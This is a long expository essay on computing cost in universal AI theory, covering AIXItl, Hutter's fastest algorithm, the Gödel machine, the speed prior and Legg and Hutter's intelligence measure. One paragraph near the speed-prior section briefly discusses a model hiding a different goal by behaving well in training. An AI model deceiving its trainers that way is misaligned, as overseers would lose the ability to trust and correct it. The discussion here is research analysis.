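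In the three-agent example, suppose AIXItl has limits of 1,000 steps and 20 bits, and that Reflex and Learner qualify but Searcher is too slow. AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as Learner's, but AIXItl uses about 1.05 billion steps per round. That is slightly more than Searcher uses, and Searcher gets more reward than Learner in every environment. If we compare only agents that use at most 1,000 steps per round, Learner comes first and AIXItl is not eligible.

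Hutter would have preferred an agent that runs within t steps and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that does. He suspected that no such agent exists, and settled for one that takes a constant multiple of t. He also mentioned a practical problem with switching between programs. A program that is good from the start can be poor when it takes over in the middle, just as a chess player who takes over someone else's game may not be able to continue the plan.

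### The fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

The algorithm in Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) avoids the factor of 2^l in many cases where the problem is exactly specified. The user supplies a program p* that gives the right answer for every input x, however slowly. The algorithm then looks for a faster program that provably gives the same answers, running three processes in parallel.

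Process A uses 10% of the computing time to go through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same answer as p* and never exceeds a time bound given by a formula that depends on the input, it adds p and the bound to a list. Process B uses another 10% to calculate the bounds for the input x and track the lowest. It divides its time as universal search does, so short programs with short formulas get more time.

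Process C uses the other 80% to run the program with the lowest bound so far, beginning with p*. It allows the program 1 step, then restarts with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. At each restart, it switches to a program with a lower bound if B has found one. The algorithm returns the answer as soon as a program finishes. The answer doesn't need to be checked, because the proof covers every input.

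For any program p with such a proof,

total time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

where t(x) is the time bound for p and s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that bound. The constants d and c depend on p but not on x.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Suppose p takes 1,024 steps. C counts a run as successful only if the program finishes in fewer steps than the limit, so p fails with a limit of 1,024 and succeeds with a limit of 2,048. The runs take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 steps in total. C gets only 80% of the time, so the whole algorithm takes about 5,119 steps, just under 5 × 1,024.

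The exponential factors are now in the constants d and c. Hutter puts d at 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the formula), and c at about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. Levin's factor of 2^l multiplies the running time, whereas Hutter's search for the proof adds a fixed amount of time. The search also runs only once if the user has many inputs, because process A can keep its list.

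For a program of 20 bits with an unrealistically short proof of 40 bits, universal search needs at most 4.2 million times the program's running time. Hutter's algorithm needs 5 times the running time plus about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ steps, if we ignore the smaller middle term. The two guarantees are equal when the program runs for 34 billion steps. At a billion steps, universal search's guarantee is better by a factor of about 34, and at a trillion, Hutter's is better by a factor of about 30. A proof of 1,000 bits would raise the fixed term in Hutter's guarantee to about 10³⁰⁹ steps.

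Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n steps existed. If one exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method for large n. Universal search is unsuitable here because it would have to check every candidate product, and the best check Hutter knew of took as long as the n^2.81 method.

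Hutter's algorithm considers only programs whose correctness and time bound can be proved. This restriction is essential because Manuel Blum had shown that for some problems there is no fastest program, and every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. If the time bound is slow to calculate, the middle term can be large and the algorithm loses most of its advantage. The algorithm also requires an exact specification of the problem, which rules out most of what an agent has to do in an unfamiliar environment.

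The word "shortest" in the title refers to a further result, that Hutter's algorithm adds only a fixed number of bits to p*, the shortest program that provably computes the function. The combined program is therefore almost as short as possible, and on large inputs it is also nearly as fast as any program with a suitable proof. Under Levin complexity, a longer program can be rated as simpler if it saves enough time. In Hutter's result, extra bits save only a finite number of steps, though that number can be as large as c.

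### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment, a proof searcher, and axioms about its hardware, its environment and its goal. It rewrites itself when it has proved that doing so is better than continuing to search. Since continuing to search leaves open every rewrite it might find later, Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial proof searcher.

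A Gödel machine's goal can take computing time into account, so even a constant-factor saving can justify rewriting its own code. Schmidhuber estimates that the constants in Hutter's two algorithms are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He imagines an environment that rewards every press of a lever. AIXItl would earn no reward during its long preparation. A Gödel machine that starts out running AIXItl could find a short proof that it should stop preparing and press the lever.

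This approach works only if the machine can easily find the proof. Its first proof searcher is a form of universal search, which has a large constant of its own, and some improvements have no proof. The theorem shows that a rewrite is worth making once the machine has proved that it is, but doesn't limit how long finding the proof will take.

### Why constants matter for ranking agents

Optimality up to a constant factor cannot rank agents by efficiency, because an algorithm that is optimal in this sense would still be optimal if it waited a trillion steps after each step of work.

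Optimality up to a constant factor means even less for a finite number of problems. If two programs both solve the same million problems, the difference in their running times never exceeds some constant factor, so every program that solves them all is optimal in this sense. Real agents only ever face a finite number of problems, so the constant accounts for the entire difference in their computing time.

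Hutter's 2002 paper compares two versions of universal search. The first gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on, so the 50th program gets one step in about 10¹⁵. The second allocates time according to program length, as in the previous section. Hutter shows that the two are equivalent up to a constant, because the second version is itself a program on the first version's list. He still recommends the second, "because also constants matter".

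In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Schmidhuber compares a constant-factor slowdown to losing the Olympic 100 meters. The last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, but will not find that comforting. He prefers additive constants to multiplicative ones, but says that either kind can make a method useless, and that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe.

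In the three-agent example, Searcher takes a million times as many steps as Learner. If constant factors do not count, the two have the same computing cost and are ranked by reward alone. Searcher then comes first, as it does under a definition that ignores computing cost.

Hutter defends the theory as a statement of the problem, not as a practical solution. Unlimited computation would make perfect chess easy, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined exactly what that task is. AIXI is meant to define intelligent behavior in general exactly, which leaves what Hutter calls "(mere) computational questions". People who think intelligence consists largely of using computation well would say these are the main questions.

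The stronger part of the defense is that an ideal can guide approximations. Hutter's precedent is Solomonoff's incomputable theory of prediction, which researchers scaled down to the minimum description length principle, a practical way of choosing between statistical models. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) also cites an approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Leike and Hutter argue that such an ideal is useless as a guide to practical research unless it is limit computable. AIXI in its original form is not limit computable, but their version with a margin of error is.

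AIXI is incomputable, so it falls outside the class of environments it considers. This means it cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory with idealized agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations and can therefore form consistent predictions about one another.

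Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as approximating the same ideal with limited resources. But they acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine. Thermodynamics does, however, give engineers a maximum efficiency to compare a real engine against. AIXI sets a maximum for expected reward, but it provides no measure of how much computation an agent should need to get close to that maximum.

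## The speed prior, 2002 to 2016

AIXI weights possible environments by program length alone. A program that takes 40,000 years to produce its first observation gets the same weight as an equally long program that takes a second. In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, a probability distribution that a predictor starts with and updates as data come in. It gives less weight to data that take long to compute.

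The speed prior replaces Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs in the same way as AIXI's mixture ξ but predicts data that do not depend on actions. Schmidhuber assumes that a deterministic program computes everything we observe, including events that look random, whereas Solomonoff assumed only that the probabilities are computable. The idea first appeared in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), which imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on a computer with limited resources. This programmer would sensibly use the fastest method of computing everything, and would be less likely to run a computation the more resources it needs. An observer inside one of these universes should therefore expect it to be one that needs few resources to compute.

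This leads to the postulate that all the data the fastest method cannot produce within t steps should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber supports the postulate by pointing out that most of the data on your computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, and very little took days.

### The phases of FAST

Schmidhuber's fastest method is an algorithm called FAST. It has the same phases as universal search, with 2^(i−l) steps for a program of l bits in phase i, but it writes down every output instead of checking it. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight. The speed prior of a string of bits x is

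S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × [Σ 2^(−length(p))]

The outer sum is over all phases i, and the inner sum is over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i.

Suppose the 3-bit program from the universal search example outputs x. It needs 5 steps, so it first succeeds in phase 6, where it contributes 2^(−6) × 2^(−3) = 1/512. It succeeds again in every later phase, contributing half as much each time, for a total of 1/256. If the program needed 5,000 steps, it would first succeed in phase 16, and its total would be 1/262,144.

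A 4-bit program that needs 5 steps contributes 1/1,024 in total, a quarter as much as the 3-bit program. Length counts twice, because the longer program succeeds one phase later and also has half the weight within each phase. In general, a program of l bits that takes t steps contributes between one and two times

2^(−2l) / t

An extra bit therefore helps only if it makes the program more than about four times faster. Under Levin complexity, the program only has to become twice as fast.

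### A string with a short but slow program

In this example, two programs can produce the same 60-bit string. One is 30 bits long and runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. The other is 70 bits long, contains the string and prints it in 128 steps. The last column of the table is for a 2016 variant of the speed prior that counts length only once.

| | Solomonoff's prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2016 variant |
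|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight of a program | 2^(−l) | 2^(−2l) / t | 2^(−l) / t |
| Slow program | 2^(−30) | 2^(−160) | 2^(−130) |
| Printing program | 2^(−70) | 2^(−147) | 2^(−77) |

Solomonoff's prior gives the slow program about a trillion times the weight of the printing program, while Schmidhuber's gives the printing program 8,192 times the weight of the slow one.

This changes the prediction of the next bit. Suppose the slow program's next bit is 1. A printing program can add a 0 as easily as a 1, so printing programs make neither bit more likely. If these are the only programs, a 1 is almost certain under Solomonoff's prior, while both bits are about equally likely under the speed prior.

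More data can reverse this. Each further bit of the string makes the printing program one bit longer, which divides its weight by four under Schmidhuber's prior. If the slow program keeps predicting correctly and its running time barely grows, it regains the greater weight after seven more bits, or after 54 under the 2016 variant. So a slow world remains possible under a speed prior, but it requires more evidence. If each new bit doubled the slow program's running time, the slow program would never regain the greater weight under the 2016 variant.

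### What the two priors can predict

Schmidhuber showed that his prior predicts well when the data come from a similar prior. There was no guarantee for other data until Filan, Hutter and Leike published *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). They studied both his prior and the variant in the table, which they based on Levin complexity (Kt). They showed that the variant also satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate that all strings no program can produce within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

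Their predictor guesses the next bit, sees the right answer and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. They compare it with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. If L is the informed predictor's expected loss over the first n bits, then

extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D)

Here D measures how much less probability the prior gives to the data than the true distribution does. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

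For the Kt variant, D grows no faster than the logarithm of n if an algorithm can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. Over 5,000 tosses, the informed predictor always predicts heads and is wrong about 1,000 times. If D is 20, the Kt variant makes at most 323 more mistakes on average.

The proof does not work for Schmidhuber's prior on random data. Any program that reproduces random coin tosses must contain most of them, and his prior counts this length twice. The resulting limit on D can then grow in proportion to n, which would make the guarantee useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for Schmidhuber's prior on random sequences, but they left the question open.

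When a program computes a sequence deterministically in polynomial time, predictors using either prior make a number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. For example, if a 100-bit program produces the first n bits in n² steps, Schmidhuber's prior gives these bits a probability of at least 2^(−200)/n². The predictor then makes at most 332 mistakes in the first million bits and at most 335 in the first two million. With the Kt variant, the limit for the first million is 193.

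### How long the predictions take

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both priors can be computed to any desired accuracy, by running the phases of FAST until the remaining phases can change the result by less than the allowed error.

For Schmidhuber's prior, all phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k). A string of n bits has a probability of at least roughly 2^(−2n), because a program can print it directly, so somewhat more than 2n phases are enough, which takes time exponential in n. For a 50-bit string with no shorter description, the method needs at least about 100 phases, and phase 100 alone can take 40,000 years on the machine above.

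The Kt variant is much slower to compute, because a huge number of long programs that finish quickly can still add up to about 1/k after k phases. The method then needs on the order of 2ⁿ phases for an n-bit string, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of phases. Even a 10-bit string can require thousands of phases, and phase 1,000 may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a short program could calculate its prediction for each bit and output the opposite. This would produce a sequence computable in polynomial time on which the predictor is always wrong, but both priors make only logarithmically many mistakes on such sequences. By the same reasoning, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in a class like this cannot belong to the class itself. Similarly, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann conclude that no computable learning algorithm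 can learn all computable data.

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Kt variant |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic polynomial-time sequences | Logarithmically many mistakes | Logarithmically many mistakes |
| Random sequences with polynomial-time probabilities | Open | Extra loss of order √(n log n) at most |
| Time to compute, any string | Exponential at most | Doubly exponential at most |
| Time to compute, deterministic polynomial-time sequences | Polynomial | Exponential at most |

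The most encouraging entry is the polynomial time in the last row, because it covers sequences that Schmidhuber's prior also predicts well. But it hides a factor of at least 2^(2l) for a sequence whose program has l bits. That is about a trillion for a 20-bit program and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program.

Filan and colleagues also left open whether better guarantees are possible and how far the computing times could fall, since the gap between "not polynomial" and "doubly exponential" is wide. They suggested mixing probability distributions directly, each discounted by its own computing time, but did not know how long this mixture would take to compute.

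### Later results

Much of the later work concerns *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most computer scientists believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) links them to the difficulty of measuring Kolmogorov complexity with a limit on running time. One-way functions exist if and only if no efficient general-purpose method can predict data from efficient processes. Goldberg and colleagues explain how to predict such data efficiently, given an efficient way to estimate time-bounded complexity.

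*The program is still there* (2026) gives a more concrete result. If one-way functions exist, there are strings of N bits that a fast program of about √N bits can generate, yet no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, that would mean a generator of roughly 1,000 bits exists, but an efficient search would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits. The theorem holds for large N, with no stated threshold. It is compatible with the polynomial time in the table, which applies when the program stays the same as the sequence grows. In the theorem, the program grows with the sequence, which increases the factor of 2^(2l).

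Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, avoid part of the problem by setting an easier task. Their learner receives data points from an unknown process and has to predict a label for each, such as "yes" or "no", but does not have to learn to predict the process itself. A fixed rule determines the labels, and the learner knows that the rule belongs to a certain limited class. They prove that one algorithm can learn the labels under every process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time limit, with fewer mistakes if the process has a short, fast program. Unlike the Kt variant, the algorithm needs a time limit chosen in advance.

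Two other papers give less reason for optimism about practical use. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) objects that the speed prior probably keeps a weakness of Solomonoff's theory, since nobody knows an effective way to search the space of all programs. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) uses several priors to forecast whether further search will find a shorter description of some data. The speed prior gives the most pessimistic forecast, which is in effect that the search will find nothing shorter.

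AI safety researchers also use the term "speed prior" more loosely, for a bias towards fast computation in training. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) discusses whether this bias could prevent a model from hiding a different goal by behaving well in training. A model that does this has to keep track of both goals, which takes extra computation. The rebuttal is that a fast model may learn by looking for simple solutions, which could bring the deception back.

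### Is the true environment cheap to compute?

The Great Programmer argument for the speed prior is weak. We don't know whether such a programmer exists or how much computing power it would have. The files on a computer are a biased sample, because people seldom start computations that take years.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, draws testable predictions from the idea. He predicts that large-scale quantum computation will not work well, and that apparently random events such as radioactive beta decay follow a fast pseudorandom program that we could discover. He also predicts that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far, so the probability of it lasting 1,024 times longer is less than one in a thousand. He concedes that the prediction about randomness might never be refuted, since failing to find the program does not show that there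 is none.

The quantum prediction is the easiest to test. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes experiments that can check quantum processors on problems that are hard for classical computers. This is some evidence against the prediction as Schmidhuber first stated it. In the later lecture, he accepts that simulating quantum systems may work well and doubts only universal machines, the kind that could break codes. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) develops quantum algorithms for computing a finite version of the speed prior.

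A better argument is that scientists have done well by assuming that nature follows simple, efficient mechanisms. Voitovych and colleagues connect this belief with the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds roughly that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any physical process. They assume the thesis without trying to prove it. A working large-scale quantum computer would probably violate it. A world that a quantum machine can compute quickly could then take an extremely long time to compute on an ordinary one, and its weight would depend on which machine is the reference. The thesis also does not explain why the probability should fall as 1/t rather than, say, 1/t² or 1/√t.

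Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, known to map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly as many of them map 0 to 9 as map 0 to 0. It does not help that explanations that take little computing worked for earlier functions, because expecting them to work for the next one also goes beyond the data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise concludes that every learning method has restrictive assumptions without a strict justification, and recommends trying to understand what they are.

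Ebtekar and colleagues defend a prior on different grounds. They favor methods accessible to us given the information we already have, and do not claim that the world is simple in any absolute sense. Their proposal still ignores running time, but a similar defense would suit the speed prior better than the Great Programmer argument does. A predictor with limited computing time cannot use a hypothesis that takes 40,000 years to run, so it has good reason to leave the hypothesis out of the calculation, even though the hypothesis could still be true. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses priors based on resource-bounded complexity in this spirit, as computable approximations to Solomonoff's.

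### A speed prior inside an agent

Schmidhuber also proposed an agent, AIS, which is AIXI with the speed prior in place of Solomonoff's. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes AIS as computable, because it can calculate expected rewards to any accuracy in finite time. But its definition doesn't reward it for using less computation. AIS assigns low probability to environments that are slow to compute, and it may use an enormous amount of computation to calculate those probabilities.

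In the three-agent example, suppose an agent knows that it is in E1, E2 or E3. If it weights them by program length alone, their probabilities are 62%, 31% and 8%. With weights of 2^(−2l)/t, they become 99.1%, 0.1% and 0.8%, so the agent can almost ignore E2. Learner's expected reward, averaged over the environments, rises from 0.68 to 0.80, and Reflex's rises from 0.35 to 0.50. Searcher still ranks first with an expected reward of 1, because its billion steps do not lower its score.

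Schaul and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of computing time separately. They include the environment's computing time in its complexity and propose that the agent's computing time should affect its score.

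## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, 2005 to 2007

Hutter's original order of agents, with AIXI at the top, leaves many pairs unranked. If one agent has the higher expected reward after some histories and another agent does after others, neither ranks above the other. Giving each agent a single number solves this. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) outlined such a number in two pages, meant to capture an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) derived it more fully. Legg and Hutter's long version, published in November 2007, also defends leaving out computing cost.

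### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter drew their definition from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. David Wechsler, who designed a widely used intelligence test, described intelligence as the ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with the environment. Others described it as the ability to learn from experience or adjust to new situations. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is a property of an agent that interacts with an environment, can succeed or fail there, and does not fully know the environment in advance.

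To turn this into a formula, they first need a way to tell the agent its goal. They can't assume it understands language, so they use reward, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. The environment determines when the agent gets a reward, so a complete description of the environment also specifies the goal.

The total reward must then be finite. The usual method is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward i rounds ahead by γⁱ, where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and as 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so an agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. A larger γ extends this horizon, but some tasks will always need a longer one. Legg and Hutter also want a single definition, and each value of γ would give a different one. They therefore admit only environments whose total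 reward never exceeds 1, however it is spread over the rounds. The expected total reward V(π, μ) of agent π in environment μ is then between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment of this kind that a program can simulate. A wider set would include environments that have no finite description, and no computer could test an agent in those.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.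 If simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, which gives

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum is over all the admitted environments μ. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ is also between 0 and 1.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can be very different from its difficulty. For example, an extremely complicated environment has a small weight even if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

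An agent can have a high Υ without making the best choice every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You keep the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds, yes is the sensible answer, but the stranger will shoot you if you give it in round 13. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A program for this game has to include the exception in round 13, so it should be longer than a program for the same game without the gun. An agent that says yes therefore loses reward in an environment with a small weight and earns reward in one with a larger weight.

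*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that the definition is a careful attempt but rejects its use of Occam's razor. Any alternative would still need to give environments unequal weights, so the disagreement can only be about which environments should count more.

The 2006 paper also writes Υ as an average reward. Suppose someone draws an environment at random, with a probability of 2^(−K) for each, and lets the agent act in it. Υ is the agent's average reward, counting the small chance of drawing no environment as a reward of zero. AIXI always chooses the actions that maximize this average, so no agent can have a higher Υ.

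### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check whether the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low. It is excellent at chess but useless in nearly all of the infinitely many other environments. Chess adds little to its score because the shortest program for chess is fairly long. If that program had 500 bits, perfect play would add at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹.

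A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of which action it took after each observation and how much reward followed. When it sees the same observation again, it picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%.

This learner cannot solve a game that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, because its table does not include the previous action. A version whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate. Both versions fail in another game, where the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide. Climbing brings no reward, but in the next round the agent slides down and gets 16 times the reward for resting in that round. Over the two rounds, climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that only maximizes its next reward stays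 at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that plans two rounds ahead learns to climb.

Legg and Hutter conclude that each of these additions raises Υ, which is plausible, but they do not prove it. In the alternation game, the basic learner would probably earn less than the random agent, because it mostly repeats the action with the best record, while the random agent switches half the time. The learner has to make up for this in other environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to show which has the higher Υ. They also do not know how humans would compare with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

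*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments of at most 100 bits of complexity, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The cutoff is only rough, because complicated environments each have a tiny weight but are so numerous that their combined weight falls slowly as programs get longer.

The higher-ranked agents in these examples tend to need more computation. A table of two rounds is larger than a table of one, planning takes extra steps, and AIXI needs more computation than any computer can provide. The gains in reward raise Υ, with no deduction for the extra computation.

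### Where computing cost drops out

Υ does not depend on how much computation the agent uses. K(μ) describes only the environment. V(π, μ) also depends on the agent, but π specifies only how the agent acts, and each round lasts until it has acted. Schaul and colleagues point out that two agents that act identically therefore have the same Υ, even if one needs infinitely more computation and would never get to act in practice. Legg and Hutter explicitly allow π to be an incomputable function or a person pressing buttons.

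Speed could affect the score without any change to the formula if the agent were described differently. Suppose each round were one tick of a clock, and an agent that was still computing had to output "wait". A fast program and a slow one would then be different functions, because the slow one would output "wait" after histories where the fast one already acts. The slow program would receive less reward in any environment that rewards acting early. Memory and energy use would still not affect the score, unless using less of them made the agent faster.

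### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter list four definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, and call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computation is unavoidable, every agent is subject to it, so the definition does not need to mention it. They suggest that this applies to the definitions by David Poole and colleagues, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and by Ray Kurzweil. If the limits are avoidable, including them is a mistake, because someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent.

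In 1976, Newell and Simon described general intelligent action as having the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". "Superfluous" is a fair description of these limits if the phrase mainly means that no real system can cope with everything, since removing it would not obviously change which of two agents is more intelligent. But the phrase could also mean that the right behavior has to come soon enough, which Υ does not require.

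The argument fails against Kurzweil, who defined intelligence in 2000 as the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". All agents have limited resources, but some use them better than others, so it is not superfluous for a definition to include how well they use them. If two machines behave identically and one takes a thousand times as long, both obey the same physical limits and have the same Υ. Under Kurzweil's definition, the faster machine is more intelligent, because it could spend the time it saves on other goals.

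Kurzweil's definition has a different problem. The word "optimally" means that it compares an agent with the best possible use of the same resources, so a tiny machine that makes perfect use of 10 steps could count as more intelligent than a powerful one that wastes a few. In the three-agent example, Reflex might be the best possible agent with 10 steps, while a better program might get Searcher's rewards in far fewer than a billion. The table does not show whether either is true, so it is not enough to rank the three agents by Kurzweil's definition.

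The remaining definition, from Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has fixed speed and memory, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment and under time pressure.

Wang considers "insufficient" stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are sufficient for every sum it accepts, so it does not need intelligence in this sense. By "adapt", Wang means trying to adjust based on past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the attempt fails. Saying yes in round 13 of the game with the gun would count as adapting. Such choices also raise Υ, but only because they bring more reward on average across environments.

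Resources are insufficient only relative to the tasks a system faces, so a vastly more powerful computer would still qualify as intelligent under this definition if it also faced problems too hard for it. The definition excludes only machines that have enough resources for everything they encounter, a consequence Wang accepts. *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats the definition as an example of the "wrong" case and replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties. A limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. If a system has sufficient knowledge and resources for its goals, Wang would call what it does computation. Under this definition, AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ, is not intelligent.

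So far, this is largely a dispute about what to call two kinds of system, and Wang describes the definition behind Υ as different rather than wrong. Wang's appeal to ordinary usage is harder to dismiss. Every intelligence test Wang knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and people don't usually call it intelligent to evaluate all possibilities and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

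Legg and Hutter seem to share some of this intuition. They write that arithmetic is trivial for a machine, so it does not appear to meaningfully test the machine's intelligence, and that even chess can be largely reduced to brute-force search. Under their formula, however, a chess program gets the same credit for winning by brute force as for winning by insight.

Legg and Hutter make a related objection to a definition by W. D. Smith, which includes only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems, they argue, those agents would surely be more intelligent. That is a good reason not to limit the problems in a definition, but it does not show that a definition should ignore the time an agent takes, because it could include the harder problems and still penalize slow solutions.

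### The rat with human abilities

Legg and Hutter use their example of a rat with human abilities to argue that people do not judge intelligence relative to the resources it requires. If the rat's brain were 500 times smaller than a human's, a measure that divided ability by brain size would give the rat 500 times a human's intelligence, which few people would accept.

The example is a good argument against dividing performance by resources, but none of the definitions above involves that calculation. Under Newell and Simon's definition, the rat and the human show the same scope of intelligent action. Under Wang's, both adapt with insufficient resources, and having less does not in itself make the rat more intelligent. The example is more of a problem for Kurzweil, because the rat arguably makes better use of its brain.

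The example also leaves out time. We naturally imagine that the rat answers about as quickly as the human. If it gave equally good answers but took a century over each problem a person solves in a minute, it would be much less obvious that the rat was as intelligent as the human. Υ would still give both the same score, because it ignores how long an agent takes to choose each action. The argument therefore supports ignoring brain size or energy better than it supports ignoring time.

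### Lookup tables that approach AIXI's score

Legg and Hutter answer Block's lookup machine by saying that they do not care how efficient a successful agent is. John Searle objects that a system could behave intelligently without understanding anything, and they reply similarly that understanding matters to them only if it measurably affects performance.

Like Deep Blue, Block's machine would have a low Υ, because it can only hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. To challenge the formula, a table would need to cover many environments, and such tables exist mathematically. A finite set of environments has nearly all the weight in Υ, and the total reward in each is at most 1, so almost no reward is left after enough rounds. A finite table of AIXI's actions for those rounds can therefore come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

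If an environment gives a reward of up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, the first 20 rounds contain all but about a millionth of the available reward. If each round can bring any of ten different perceptions, a table of AIXI's actions for those 20 rounds needs about 10²⁰ entries. Nobody knows how to fill in the table correctly, because no program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly. But an agent that had the table could choose its actions with very little computation.

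Legg and Hutter mention that a theorem might one day show a limit on the Υ of computable agents. The table is a computable agent, so the only such limit is AIXI's own score. A lower limit would require restricting the agent's resources.

Counting only the computation per action would not solve the problem of lookup tables, since looking up an entry can be quick. A definition would also have to count memory, or the work of making the table. Legg and Hutter cite David Dowe's proposal to require a compressed representation of the subject as well as good conversation. Dowe's requirement, which Υ lacks, would rule out Block's machine because of its size, however fast it answered.

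### Efficiency as a separate goal

Legg and Hutter say a key goal of artificial intelligence is to find algorithms with the greatest "efficiency of intelligence", meaning the most intelligence per unit of computation. An engineer would first measure what an agent achieves and then measure the resources it uses. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) does this for energy, using Υ as its example of a measure of achievement. Legg and Hutter still used separate terms for intelligence and algorithmic efficiency in 2026.

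Keeping reward and computation separate avoids having to decide how much reward a given saving in computation is worth. But someone choosing between a strong agent that uses a lot of computation and a weaker one that uses little still has to make that decision. In the three-agent example, Searcher has the highest Υ and Reflex the lowest, but the order reverses for Υ per step, where Searcher is last by a wide margin.

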